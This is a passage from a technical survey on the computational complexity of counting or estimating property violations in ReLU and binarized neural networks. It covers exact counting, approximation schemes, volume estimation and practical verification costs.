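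Marzouk and colleagues express the calculation as a tensor train, which is a chain of matrices. Each input bit i has two matrices, Aᵢ(0) and Aᵢ(1), which describe how the state changes when the bit is 0 or 1. Multiplying one matrix per bit, with a fixed vector at each end, gives the network's output on that input. By the distributive law, we can sum the outputs over all 2ⁿ inputs by adding the two matrices for each bit first:

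$$\text{number of violations} = u^{\top}\bigl(A_1(0)+A_1(1)\bigr)\cdots\bigl(A_n(0)+A_n(1)\bigr)\,v.$$

Here u marks the starting state and v marks the states that lead to a violation. Many processors can share the work by multiplying neighbouring matrices in pairs, then multiplying the results in pairs, and so on.

The same method works for ReLU networks with 0/1 inputs, provided that the first layer has few neurons and small whole-number weights. We tabulate how many inputs give each combination of first-layer sums, run the later layers once per combination, and add up the counts for the combinations that cause a violation. To count only inputs that differ from a given image in at most k bits, we also track the number of differing bits in the table.

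### A fixed number of real inputs

Many control systems have only a few inputs, such as speeds and angles, but these are real numbers, so counting violations means measuring their volume. The time needed to add up this volume piece by piece depends on how many linear pieces the network can have.

A ReLU neuron in the first layer switches on at a hyperplane, which is a point if the network has one input, a line if it has two and a plane if it has three. Let r(n, d) be the largest number of cells into which n hyperplanes can divide a d-dimensional space. The first n − 1 hyperplanes cut the last one into at most r(n − 1, d − 1) parts, and each part splits one existing cell in two. This gives r(n, d) = r(n − 1, d) + r(n − 1, d − 1), and therefore

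$$r(n,d) = \binom{n}{0}+\binom{n}{1}+\dots+\binom{n}{d}.$$

For fixed d, r(n, d) grows like nᵈ, a bound that *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) credits to Zaslavsky. Inside each cell, the first layer's outputs are linear functions of the input, so each second-layer neuron again switches on at a hyperplane, and these hyperplanes divide the cell into at most r(n, d) smaller cells. A network with h hidden layers of n neurons each therefore has at most r(n, d)ʰ cells, which grows like n^(hd).

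| Inputs (d) | Bound on pieces, one hidden layer of 100 neurons | Two hidden layers of 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 10,201 |
| 2 | 5,051 | 2.6 × 10⁷ |
| 5 | 7.9 × 10⁷ | 6.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| 10 | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 3.8 × 10²⁶ |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ |

The volume of each piece is also easy to compute when d is fixed. If the conditions on inputs and outputs are linear, the violations in a piece form a polytope. Each corner of the polytope lies on d of its bounding hyperplanes, so there are only polynomially many corners. We can cut the polytope into simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three) and compute the volume of each with a determinant. So if the number of inputs and the number of hidden layers are both fixed, we can compute the exact violation rate in polynomial time. The same is true for inputs on a grid, because Barvinok's algorithm from the 1990s counts the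 grid points in a polytope in polynomial time for fixed d.

A polynomial-time algorithm can still be far too slow in practice. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons each, so the bound is r(50, 5)⁶, or about 1.8 × 10³⁸ pieces. A trained network may have far fewer pieces, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

An algorithm that takes time N^c multiplied by some function of the input dimension d, where N is the length of the network's description and c is a constant, would be much better than one that takes time N^d. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove that no such algorithm can decide whether a network with one hidden layer ever has a positive output, unless a similar algorithm can find k vertices of a graph that are all connected to each other. Most complexity theorists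 think that unlikely. If a positive output is the violation, any violations have positive volume, so computing the volume is at least as hard.

Under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, a reduction by Froese and colleagues also rules out running times of N^(d^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε > 0. They had used the same reduction with the Exponential Time Hypothesis to conclude that the exponent must grow in proportion to d, which would make listing the pieces essentially optimal, but that argument no longer works because the algorithms of October 2026 refuted the hypothesis.

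### Deep, narrow networks

The number of layers has to be fixed as well. The function

$$t(x) = 2\max(0,x) - 4\max\left(0,\ x-\tfrac12\right)$$

takes two neurons and rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval from 0 to 1, then falls back to 0 on the second half. Applying it twice gives two such peaks, and each further application doubles their number. With 30 layers, a network of just 60 neurons has 2³⁰, or about a billion, linear pieces on this interval.

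These pieces are very regular, so we could still count violations in this example. We can't in general, because counting is #P-complete for Bournez and colleagues' three-neuron-wide networks, whose allowed inputs are numbers that encode truth values.

Counting is easy for a network with a single input and one neuron per layer. Each layer computes a monotone function, so the whole network does too. Bournez and colleagues show that such a network with L layers has at most 2L + 2 linear pieces and that the inputs with output 0 form an interval. The length of this interval is the violation volume, and we can count the encoded inputs in it by comparing their digits with those of its end points. If the first neuron instead receives 100 separate input bits, counting is as hard as for a threshold neuron.

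The hard networks have to store n truth values in one number and read them back one at a time. Ordinary binary digits don't work. The first binary digit of a number between 0 and 1 changes from 0 to 1 at exactly 1/2, and a ReLU network can't jump, because it computes a continuous function. Bournez and colleagues therefore use base 4 and write 1 for true and 3 for false. A number that starts with the digit 1 lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and one that starts with 3 lies between 3/4 and 1. The network can use the gap between 1/2 and 3/4 to change its answer gradually:

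$$\text{lead}(x) = 1 + 8\max\left(0,\ x-\tfrac12\right) - 8\max\left(0,\ x-\tfrac34\right).$$

This is exactly 1 or 3 on encoded inputs. Subtracting it from 4x removes the first digit and moves the others one place to the left. The network then puts the removed digit at the end, so after n steps the number returns to its original value and the network can start on the next clause.

A second number serves as a flag. At the start of each clause, the network replaces the flag f by 3/4 + f/4, which writes a 3 in front of the flag's existing base-4 digits. The first true literal in the clause subtracts 3/4 again, which turns the 3 into a 0, and further true literals have no effect. For the running example with x₁ false and the other two variables true, the calculation goes as follows:

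| Step | Input number | Its digits | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 53/64 | 3, 1, 1 | 0 |
| First clause, (x₁ ∨ x₂), begins | 53/64 | 3, 1, 1 | 3/4 |
| Read x₁: false | 23/64 | 1, 1, 3 | 3/4 |
| Read x₂: true | 29/64 | 1, 3, 1 | 0 |
| Read x₃: not in the clause | 53/64 | 3, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Second clause, (¬x₁ ∨ x₃), begins | 53/64 | 3, 1, 1 | 3/4 |
| Read x₁: false, so ¬x₁ is true | 23/64 | 1, 1, 3 | 0 |
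| Read x₂: not in the clause | 29/64 | 1, 3, 1 | 0 |
| Read x₃: true, but the flag is already 0 | 53/64 | 3, 1, 1 | 0 |

At the end, the flag has a digit 3 for each false clause, so it is 0 exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula. Three neurons per layer are enough, because two carry out the current operation while the third stores the other number. The number of layers is proportional to the number of variables times the number of clauses.

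These networks are narrow, like the binarized networks whose violating inputs we can count in polynomial time, but their neurons carry much more information. A counter in a binarized network takes at most n + 1 values, whereas the input number here can take 2ⁿ.

### Repairing the majority theorem

Bournez and colleagues also state that it is PP-complete to decide whether such a network outputs 0 on more than half of the encoded inputs. Their proof starts from the majority question for formulas with three literals per clause, which they describe as PP-complete. But Akmal and Williams showed that this question is in P, including the version that asks for more than half. So the proof as written doesn't establish the theorem.

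The theorem is still correct, because the construction also works for clauses of any length. For each clause and each variable, the network depends only on whether the variable appears plain, negated or not at all, so a clause with 100 literals takes as many layers as one with three. For the single clause (x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃ ∨ x₄ ∨ x₅), the flag stays at 3/4 only if all five digits are 3, so the output is correctly 0 on 31 of the 32 encoded inputs. Any clause that contains both a variable and its negation is always true and can be left out. For formulas with clauses of unlimited length, deciding whether more than half of all assignments satisfy them is PP-complete, so the majority question for these networks is too.

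### Counting over the whole interval

So far, only the 2ⁿ encoded numbers count as inputs. A verifier would normally consider every real number between 0 and 1. Bournez and colleagues leave open whether counting the zeros is still #P-complete in that case, but they prove that deciding whether the output is 0 anywhere in the interval is NP-complete for networks with four neurons per layer.

The fourth neuron carries an error value that is 0 on all encoded inputs and positive almost everywhere else. The network can't move each input to the nearest encoded number because, as Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) explain in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, a continuous function from an interval to the encoded numbers has to be constant.

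The error value comes from a function F that removes the first digit if it is 1 or 3 and otherwise returns 1, which further applications of F leave unchanged. If F could be discontinuous, applying it n times would give 0 on exactly the 2ⁿ encoded inputs. But F has to be continuous, so it falls steeply from 1 to 0 just below 1/4 and just below 3/4. During each fall, F takes the values 3/4 and 1/4, and the next application of F turns both into 0.

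For n = 2, the error value is therefore 0 at eight points, only four of which are encoded inputs. In general, it is 0 at 2 · 4ⁿ⁻¹ points. For n = 10, that is 524,288 points, of which 1,024 are encoded inputs.

These extra points change the count but not the answer to the yes-or-no question. Before the network evaluates the clauses, a filter replaces the input with an encoded number or a value very close to an encoded number, so the network never outputs 0 if the formula is unsatisfiable. For n = 2, the filter turns both of the extra points just below 1/4 into 5/16, the code for "true, true". If this assignment satisfies the formula, the network outputs 0 at three points instead of one.

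To preserve the count, Bournez and colleagues would need a filter that maps each input to a different encoded number. They also leave open the case of two neurons per layer, where they conjecture that even deciding whether the output is ever 0 is NP-hard.

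## Which networks allow efficient approximate counting?

No FPRAS exists for ReLU networks in general unless NP = RP. Some restricted networks do have one, even though counting their violations exactly is #P-complete. The simplest is a single threshold neuron. For larger networks, whether an FPRAS exists often depends on whether the inputs are bits or real numbers. It also depends on whether we estimate the number of violations or the number of safe inputs, which are the allowed inputs that satisfy the property.

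### One threshold neuron

Suppose a neuron has three binary inputs with weights 3, 5 and 7, and a threshold of 10. When all three inputs are 1, the sum is 15, so the neuron still fires if we switch off inputs with a total weight of at most 5. We can switch off nothing, only the 3 or only the 5, so the neuron fires on 3 of the 8 input combinations. Counting these combinations is an instance of #Knapsack, the problem of counting the sets of objects that fit in a knapsack. Here the objects have weights 3, 5 and 7, and the knapsack has capacity 5.

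Barceló and colleagues use this translation for every threshold neuron. They start from the input with the largest sum, and changing any input bit lowers the sum by the absolute value of that bit's weight. The capacity is the largest sum minus the threshold. With weights 3, −5 and 7 and threshold 5, for example, the largest sum is 10, so the capacity is again 5 and the neuron again fires on 3 inputs. Unlike the subtraction in the #P-completeness proof, this translation preserves the count, so an estimate within 1% for the knapsack is also within 1% for the neuron.

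The exact method for small weights uses a table with one column for each possible sum, which is far too wide if the weights have hundreds of digits. We can't simply round the sums, because a tiny error can greatly change the count. Suppose 100 objects each weigh 10³⁰. If the knapsack's capacity is 10³⁰, 101 sets fit (the empty set and each single object), but if the capacity is lower by 1, only the empty set fits.

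Stefankovic, Vempala and Vigoda (2010), in *A Deterministic Polynomial-time Approximation Scheme for Counting Knapsack Solutions*, avoid this problem by turning the table around. Its columns stand for numbers of sets, and its entries are capacities. Let τ(i, a) be the smallest capacity at which at least a sets of the first i objects fit. For the weights 3, 5 and 7, the table is:

| Objects | 1 set | 2 sets | 3 sets | 4 sets | 5 sets | 6 sets | 7 sets | 8 sets |
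|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 3, 5 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 3, 5, 7 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 15 |

The last entry in the bottom row that is at most 5 is in the column for 3 sets, so the count is 3. Each row follows from the one above by the rule

$$\tau(i,a)=\min_{0\le\alpha\le1}\ \max\bigl\{\tau(i-1,\ \alpha a),\ \ \tau(i-1,\ (1-\alpha)a)+w_i\bigr\}.$$

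Here α is the share of the a sets that leave out object i. For example, to fit 4 sets in the bottom row, we can use 3 sets without the 7, which need capacity 5, and 1 set with it, which needs capacity 7. Every other way to divide the 4 sets needs a capacity of at least 8, so the entry is 7.

The full table can have 2ⁿ columns, but now we can round, because the columns are counts and we only need the count to within a factor. The scheme keeps the columns for 1, Q, Q² and so on, where Q = 1 + ε/(n + 1). Each object adds an error of at most a factor Q, and reading off the answer adds one more, so the total error is at most

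$$Q^{\,n+1}\le e^{\varepsilon}.$$

For 100 inputs and ε = 0.1, about 70,000 columns are enough, instead of 2¹⁰⁰. In the small example with ε = 0.4, Q is 1.1 and the scheme returns 1.1¹⁴, or about 3.8, which is within the guaranteed factor of 1.46 of the true count, 3.

The pseudocode as printed needs a small correction. If all a sets leave out object i, the second term in the rule should impose no condition, but the pseudocode still requires a capacity of at least wᵢ. Every entry in the bottom row would then be at least 7, and the program would find no sets that fit in a knapsack of capacity 5. The definition of τ and the proof both handle this case correctly.

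Gopalan, Klivans and Meka (2010), in *Polynomial-Time Approximation Schemes for Knapsack and Related Counting Problems using Branching Programs*, independently found another deterministic scheme. They start from the decision diagram with one node for every partial sum. Working backwards from the last bit, they merge neighbouring sums if nearly the same share of the settings of the remaining bits fits after each. The merged diagram is small enough for exact counting, and it accepts every setting that fits plus a few that don't.

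This scheme also works for any input distribution that a process with few internal states can generate bit by bit. One example is the uniform distribution over all inputs that differ from a given image in exactly r bits, because the process only has to count the differences so far. Adding the estimates for r = 0, 1, ..., k gives an estimate of how many inputs within k bits of the image make the neuron fire.

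Morris and Sinclair found an FPRAS for #Knapsack in the 1990s. They used a random walk that adds or removes one random object at a time and skips any addition that would exceed the capacity. *Faster Deterministic Approximation for Counting Knapsack* (Jin, Park and Saha, 2026) lists the improvements since then and adds the fastest deterministic scheme so far.

| Method | Random choices | Running time, ignoring logarithms |
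|---|---|---|
| Random walk, 1999 | yes | slightly above n^4.5, plus n²/ε² |
| Rounded weights and sampling, 2003 | yes | n^2.5 + n²/ε² |
| Table of smallest capacities, 2010 | no | n³/ε |
| Splitting the objects into two groups, 2018 | no | n^2.5/ε^1.5 |
| Better rounding and sampling, 2025 | yes | n^1.5/ε² |
| Two balanced groups, 2026 | no | n^2.4/ε^1.4 |

The 2018 method tabulates the totals for each of two groups of objects and then combines the two tables. Jin and colleagues save time by combining only totals that are nearly equal. They sort the objects by weight and assign them alternately to the two groups. Suppose first that each object weighs the same as its partner in the other group. If a random set that fits contains only one of the two, which one it contains is as random as a fair coin toss. The two groups' totals are therefore nearly equal in all but a tiny share of the sets.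 Jin and colleagues prove that small differences between partners hardly change this, and then extend the argument to arbitrary weights.

### Several neurons that must all fire

Suppose an input is a violation only if k threshold neurons all fire. If no input variable has a positive weight in one neuron and a negative weight in another, we can translate counting the violations into a knapsack problem with k limits, for example on weight, volume and price.

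Martin Dyer's 2003 method handles any fixed number of limits. With one limit, we divide the capacity into n² equal units and round each weight down to a whole number of units, so the exact table needs only n² + 1 columns. Rounding down admits some sets that don't fit, but n objects lose less than n units in total, so each of these sets exceeds the capacity by less than 1/n of it. The heaviest object in such a set weighs more than 1/n of the capacity, so the set fits once we remove that object. Removing an object in this way produces the same fitting set from at most n others, so the rounded problem has at most n + 1 times as many solutions as the original.

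We can therefore count the solutions of the rounded problem exactly, draw random solutions from the table and check what share of them fit the original limit. This share is at least 1/(n + 1), so ordinary sampling estimates it well. With k limits, we may have to remove k objects, so the share can be as low as 1/(n + 1)ᵏ. The table must also track k totals. For 100 inputs, it has about 100 million columns with two limits and about 10²⁰ with five. Gopalan and colleagues give a deterministic version for fixed k, in which the exponent of n/ε grows like k².

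The condition on the signs is essential. The eight numbers that encode the running example, (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₃), have exactly four subsets that sum to 11,122. Suppose one neuron fires if the sum is at least 11,122, and a second, with all weights negated, fires if it is at most 11,122. The two fire together on 4 of the 256 inputs, one for each satisfying assignment. An FPRAS for such pairs of neurons would therefore give an FPRAS for #SAT, so none exists unless NP = RP.

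The same is true of a ReLU network with just two hidden neurons. If s is the weighted sum, the output

$$\max(0,\ s-11122)+\max(0,\ 11122-s)$$

is 0 on exactly these four inputs.

Approximate counting is hard when the number of neurons is not fixed, even if all weights have the same sign. A threshold neuron can compute a clause such as (x₁ ∨ x₂) by firing when x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. Counting the satisfying assignments of formulas made of such clauses has no FPRAS unless NP = RP, even if each variable appears in at most six clauses.

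### Real inputs and convex regions

If the inputs can be any real numbers between 0 and 1, the volume of the set on which all the neurons fire can be estimated efficiently, regardless of the number of neurons or the signs of their weights. Each neuron's firing condition is a linear inequality, so this set is a polytope. Computing its volume exactly is #P-hard even for one neuron, but *A Random Polynomial Time Algorithm for Approximating the Volume of Convex Bodies* (Dyer, Frieze and Kannan, 1991) gives an FPRAS for the volume of every convex region that contains one known ball and lies inside another.

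Their method writes a tiny volume as a product of ratios that aren't tiny. For example, the violations in the chain with 20 variables are the inputs with x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ ... ≤ x₂₀. Their volume is 1/20!, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, so random points in the cube would almost never land among them. If we instead add the conditions one at a time, x₁ ≤ x₂ keeps 1/2 of the cube, x₂ ≤ x₃ keeps 1/3 of what is left, and so on. None of the 19 ratios is below 1/20, so we could estimate each one by sampling from the region left by the earlier conditions, then multiply the estimates.

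In general, a single condition can cut away almost everything, so Dyer, Frieze and Kannan shrink the region gradually instead. They first transform the region K so that it contains a ball of radius 1 and lies inside a ball whose radius is polynomial in n. They then enlarge K until it covers the outer ball and shrink it back in steps of a factor 1 − 1/n. Let Kᵢ be the part of the outer ball inside the enlarged copy after i steps. K₀ is the whole ball, whose volume has a known formula, and the last region is K itself. This gives

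$$\mathrm{vol}(K)=\mathrm{vol}(K_0)\cdot\frac{\mathrm{vol}(K_1)}{\mathrm{vol}(K_0)}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{vol}(K_2)}{\mathrm{vol}(K_1)}\cdots$$

Each region has at least a quarter of the volume of the one before. For 100 inputs, there are several hundred regions.

To get random points in a region, the algorithm divides space into tiny cubes and takes a random walk from cube to neighbouring cube. At each step, the walk stays where it is with probability 1/2. Otherwise it picks one of the current cube's faces at random and crosses it, unless the cube on the other side is outside the region. The hard part of the proof is showing that the walk reaches all parts of the region about equally often after polynomially many steps. It does because a convex region has no narrow passages, meaning that any surface that divides it into two large parts must have a large area.

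The original proof requires more than 10³⁰ steps per random point for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network. For n inputs, the algorithm has to solve about n²³ convex optimization problems. Liu, Stepin and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Oracle Bounds for Isotropic Rounding*, reduced the work to about n³/ε² tests of whether a point lies in the region, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 100 inputs and an error ε of 10%, that is 10⁸ tests. The previous bottleneck was the initial transformation, which took about n^3.5 tests. Liu and colleagues speed it up by simulating a particle that travels in straight lines and bounces off the boundary. Rademacher and Vempala had earlier proved that every method needs at least about n² tests.

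The algorithm needs a ball inside the region as input. For a polytope with known inequalities, linear programming finds one or shows that the volume is 0. If we can only run the neurons but not read their weights, we may never find the region, as with the neuron that fires only on a secret password. The algorithm also depends on random choices. Bárány and Füredi proved that a deterministic algorithm that only tests points can be wrong by a factor exponential in n.

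### Why the method fails for 0/1 inputs

Suppose an input violates the property when two neurons both fire, which happens exactly when x₁ and x₂ differ by at most 1/2. With real inputs, the violations form a diagonal band that fills 3/4 of the unit square, and a random walk can move freely along it. With 0/1 inputs, the only violations are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and a walk that changes one bit at a time must pass through a safe input to get from one to the other. If a network has 50 such pairs of inputs, it has 2⁵⁰ violations, and no single-bit change leads from one to another.

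Even finding a starting point can be hard. Linear programming finds a real point that satisfies a list of linear inequalities, but finding a 0/1 point that satisfies them is NP-hard.

The volume is also a poor guide to the number of violating corners. In the networks that Katz and colleagues build from 3-SAT formulas, the violations form a polytope, so we can estimate their volume efficiently. But this volume can be large even when no corner is a violation, and estimating the number of violating corners is as hard as #SAT.

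The volume method also works for some deeper networks. If all weights after the first hidden layer are zero or positive, a ReLU network computes a convex function, because adding convex functions and applying max(0, t) both preserve convexity. The inputs on which the output is at most c then form a convex region, whose volume we can estimate.

It also covers every ReLU network with a fixed number of hidden neurons, whatever the signs of their weights. Ten neurons have at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 activation patterns, so if the conditions on inputs and outputs are linear, we can estimate the volumes of up to 1,024 polytopes and add them. But for 0/1 inputs, there is no FPRAS even for networks with two hidden neurons, unless NP = RP.

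### When one condition out of several is enough

Suppose an input violates the property if it lies in at least one of m regions, and that we know the size of each region and can draw random points from it. If the regions overlap, adding their sizes counts some inputs more than once. An estimator that Karp and Luby introduced in the 1980s corrects for this.

We pick a region with probability proportional to its size and then a random input x in that region. Let c(x) be the number of regions that contain x. An input in two regions is twice as likely to come up as an input in one, so we give it half the weight:

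$$|R_1\cup\dots\cup R_m|=\bigl(|R_1|+\dots+|R_m|\bigr)\cdot \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{c(x)}\right].$$

For example, let the violations be the inputs that satisfy (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (x₂ ∧ x₃). The first region contains (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), and the second contains (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1), so their sizes add up to 4.

| Input x | Probability of drawing it | 1/c(x) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 1/4 | 1 |
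| (0, 1, 1) | 1/4 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The average of 1/c(x) is 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/4, and 4 · 3/4 = 3 is the correct number of violations.

Since 1/c(x) is always at least 1/m, so is its average, and 3m ln(2/δ)/ε² samples are therefore enough for a relative error of ε with confidence 1 − δ. With 100 regions, an error of 10% and 99.9% confidence take about 228,000 samples. This number doesn't depend on how rare the violations are. It would be the same even if each region contained only one input in 2⁶⁰, in which case ordinary sampling would almost never find a violation.

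*Approximating the volume of unions and intersections of high-dimensional geometric objects* (Bringmann and Friedrich, 2008) extends a later version of this method to real inputs. For each point x, the algorithm tests randomly chosen regions until it finds one that contains x, instead of checking all m regions. This takes m/c(x) tests on average, so the number of tests gives an estimate of c(x), the number of regions that contain x. With 100 regions and an error of 10%, about 183,000 tests in total give 75% confidence, and repeating the procedure can raise it. Bringmann and Friedrich also prove that approximate volumes and nearly uniform random points are good enough, so the regions can be any convex bodies whose volumes we can estimate.

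The same combination works for threshold neurons with 0/1 inputs. Gopalan and colleagues show how to estimate the number of solutions to a knapsack problem and how to draw random ones. If an input violates the property when at least one of m threshold neurons fires, we can use their scheme for each neuron and the Karp–Luby method for the union. The number of neurons can grow with the network, and the weights can be positive or negative.

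### Estimating violations but not safe inputs

An input is safe in this last example if none of the m neurons fires, so it has to meet m conditions at once. We saw above that the number of such inputs has no FPRAS unless NP = RP. We can therefore efficiently estimate the number of violations within 1%, but not the number of safe inputs. Subtracting the estimated number of violations from the total doesn't help if nearly every input is a violation, because a 1% error in that estimate can be far larger than the number of safe inputs.

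For networks built from 3-SAT formulas, the Karp–Luby method efficiently estimates the number of safe inputs, but not the number of violations, which is the answer to #SAT. The method works for safe inputs because an input is safe if at least one clause is false, and each clause with three different variables is false on exactly 1/8 of the inputs.

With real inputs, this asymmetry disappears for single-layer conditions. The inputs on which all neurons fire form a convex region, and the other inputs form a union of convex regions, so we can estimate both volumes. Bringmann and Friedrich restore the asymmetry by using non-convex regions, each made by cutting a box out of one corner of the unit cube. Such a region can represent a clause without negation by leaving out the inputs on which all the clause's variables are below 1/2. An input that lies in all the regions then satisfies the formula.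 Unless NP = BPP, no efficient algorithm can estimate the volume of these inputs, even within a factor of 2^(d^0.99), where d is the number of dimensions. The removed points form a union of boxes, whose volume is easy to estimate.

ReLU networks with one hidden layer show the same asymmetry. Given a graph, use one input for each vertex and let the network compute

$$f(x)=\sum_{\text{edges } uv}\bigl(\max(0,\ x_u-x_v)+\max(0,\ x_v-x_u)\bigr),$$

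which is the sum of the differences |xᵤ − xᵥ|. At a corner of the cube, f is the number of edges between vertices with value 0 and vertices with value 1. Because f is convex, its largest value on the cube occurs at a corner, so this value is the answer to MAX-CUT.

An input is a violation if f(x) > c − 1/2, where c is a positive integer. Violations exist exactly when some division of the vertices cuts at least c edges, and deciding this is NP-complete. Because f is continuous, the set of violations has positive volume if it is nonempty. An FPRAS for this volume would therefore imply NP = RP. The safe inputs form a convex region around the centre of the cube, so their volume can be estimated efficiently.

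For a triangle, f is twice the difference between the largest and smallest input. With c = 2, the violations fill 5/32 of the cube (about 16%). With c = 3 there are none, since no way of splitting the vertices into two groups cuts all three edges. In a large graph, we might correctly estimate that the safe volume is between 99% and 100% and still not know whether a violation exists, so this estimate is the less useful of the two for a safety guarantee.

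An additive estimate is often still possible. Suppose a violation must lie in several regions at once, and we can draw random points from the smallest of them. Bringmann and Friedrich sample only from this region and count the points that also lie in all the others. The error is then at most ε times the volume of the smallest region. If that region makes up a millionth of the cube, the typical error is at least about a thousand times smaller than when sampling the same number of points from the whole cube.

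### Decision diagrams with choices

The decision diagrams that allow exact counting have exactly one path for each input. A nondeterministic diagram can contain nodes where the path branches without testing a bit, and an input is a violation if at least one of its paths ends at "violation". Such a diagram can be much smaller, but counting paths no longer gives the number of violations, because one violation can have many paths. Exact counting becomes #P-complete, since every DNF formula has a small nondeterministic diagram that first branches to one of the formula's ANDs and then tests whether the input satisfies it.

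An FPRAS exists if all paths test the bits in the same order. *Approximating Queries on Probabilistic Graphs* (2023) extends this result to inputs whose bits have different probabilities of being 1. *An FPRAS for Model Counting for Non-Deterministic Read-Once Branching Programs* (2024) allows the order to differ between paths, as long as no path tests a bit twice.

*#CFG and #DNNF admit FPRAS* (Meel and de Colnet, 2024) extends efficient approximate counting to all circuits of AND and OR gates in which negation applies only to inputs and the inputs of an AND gate have no variables in common. These are the circuits for exact counting from the previous section, without the rule that the inputs of an OR gate can't be true at the same time. Earlier methods for such circuits took slightly more than polynomial time.

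The algorithm works from the inputs up to the output. For each gate, it keeps an estimate of how many assignments make the gate true, along with many small random samples of them. At an AND gate, it combines every assignment in one child's sample with every assignment in the other's, then randomly discards most of the combinations. At an OR gate, it merges the two samples but leaves out any assignment from the second child that also makes the first child true. In the example (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (x₂ ∧ x₃), the assignment (1, 1, 1) can enter the merged sample only through the first AND, so the estimate counts it once.

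The samples for different gates aren't independent, because gates can share parts of the circuit. Meel and de Colnet accept this dependence and devote most of their proof to showing that it does little harm. The bound on the running time is of the order n¹⁵s¹⁴/ε⁴ for a circuit with n variables and s gates, once the algorithm has made the circuit shallow. For 10 variables and 100 gates, n¹⁵s¹⁴ is 10⁴³, so the theorem doesn't yet provide a practical method.

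It also doesn't help with networks that we can't translate into such a circuit. We can tell in linear time whether a circuit of this kind has a satisfying assignment, so a fast translation for every ReLU network would imply P = NP. If the circuit is a DNF formula that describes the violations, its negation is a CNF formula that describes the safe inputs, so estimating the number of safe inputs is as hard as #SAT.

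### Exact and approximate counting compared

The table combines these results with those for general networks. "None" means that no FPRAS exists unless NP = RP. For the networks of Bournez and colleagues, this applies both to counting the encoded inputs that give the output 0 and to counting those that give a different output, because deciding whether any such input exists is NP-complete in each case.

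| An input is a violation if ... | Inputs | Exact count or volume | Estimating violations | Estimating safe inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a decision diagram that tests each bit at most once accepts it | 0/1 | polynomial time | exact | exact |
| one threshold neuron fires | 0/1 | #P-complete | FPTAS | FPTAS |
| a fixed number of neurons all fire, with matching signs | 0/1 | #P-complete | FPTAS | FPRAS |
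| two neurons both fire, with any signs | 0/1 | #P-complete | none | FPRAS |
| any number of neurons all fire | 0/1 | #P-complete | none | FPRAS |
| at least one of any number of neurons fires | 0/1 | #P-complete | FPRAS | none |
| any number of neurons all fire | real | #P-hard | FPRAS | FPRAS |
| a ReLU network with a fixed number of hidden neurons breaks a linear property | real | #P-hard | FPRAS | FPRAS |
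| a ReLU network with no negative weights after the first hidden layer has an output above a limit | real | #P-hard | none | FPRAS |
| a circuit whose AND gates have inputs with no shared variables accepts it | 0/1 | #P-complete | FPRAS | none |
| a ReLU network with three neurons per layer outputs 0 | encoded bits | #P-complete | none | none |
| a general ReLU network breaks a property | 0/1 | #P-complete | none | none |
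| a general ReLU network breaks a property | real | #P-hard | none | none |

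## What does a numerical guarantee cost in practice?

A guarantee about a network's violations can take several forms, which require very different amounts of computation. The table lists these amounts for general ReLU networks with 0/1 inputs. The numbers of random runs are for 99.9% confidence.

| Guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|
| No violation exists | coNP-complete |
| There are exactly 4,096 violations | #P-complete |
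| The number of violations is within 10% of 4,096 | polynomial time with an NP oracle, but not without one unless NP = RP |
| The violation rate is within 1 percentage point of 3% | 38,000 random runs |
| The violation rate is below one in a million | 6.9 million random runs, if none of them is a violation |
| The violation rate is certainly between 2% and 4% | no efficient method known |

The first guarantee is the strongest, and it sometimes takes little time to obtain. Marzari and colleagues ran a complete verifier on five ACAS Xu networks for property 2, which concerns a distant, slower aircraft. The verifier found a violation in three networks within about 8 seconds each, and took 74 and 85 seconds to prove that the other two have none. They nevertheless list one of these two, network 3_3, among the 34 networks that violate the property, so the correct number is at most 33.

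### Deciding, estimating and counting on the same networks

Binarized networks allow the most direct comparison of the time needed to decide whether violations exist, estimate their number and count them exactly, because programs can do all three for these networks. In 2019, Baluta and colleagues trained 84 binarized networks on handwritten digits and census data. The networks had one to three hidden layers of 50 to 200 neurons, and between 6,280 and 51,410 parameters. Their tool NPAQ turned questions about these networks into 1,056 formulas, and an approximate counter finished 97.1% of them within 24 hours each. The running time did not depend on the number of solutions, so rare violations were no harder to count than common ones.

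Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) used 960 of these robustness questions to test newer tools. They built a solver that handles binarized neurons directly, instead of translating each one into many clauses, and used it inside an approximate counter. The estimates had to be within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with 80% confidence.

| Task | Finished, out of 960 |
|---|---|
| Decide whether a violation exists | 960 |
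| Estimate the count, with direct handling of neurons | 868 |
| Estimate the count, after translation into clauses | 770 |
| Count exactly, after translation into clauses | 424 |

The solver took about one second on average to decide whether a violation exists, and never more than 75 seconds. The counters had a limit of 5,000 seconds per question. Counting was harder than deciding, which matches the theory, although the theorems concern worst cases and these networks came from ordinary training. Some estimates were slow even though the solver was fast, partly because an estimate takes many calls to the solver and the parity conditions make each call harder.

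A factor of 1.8 is coarse, but it applies to rates of any size. If the estimate is ten violations per billion inputs, the true rate is between 5.6 and 18 per billion, unless the estimate has failed, which happens at most 20% of the time. Random sampling would need billions of runs to establish the same range.

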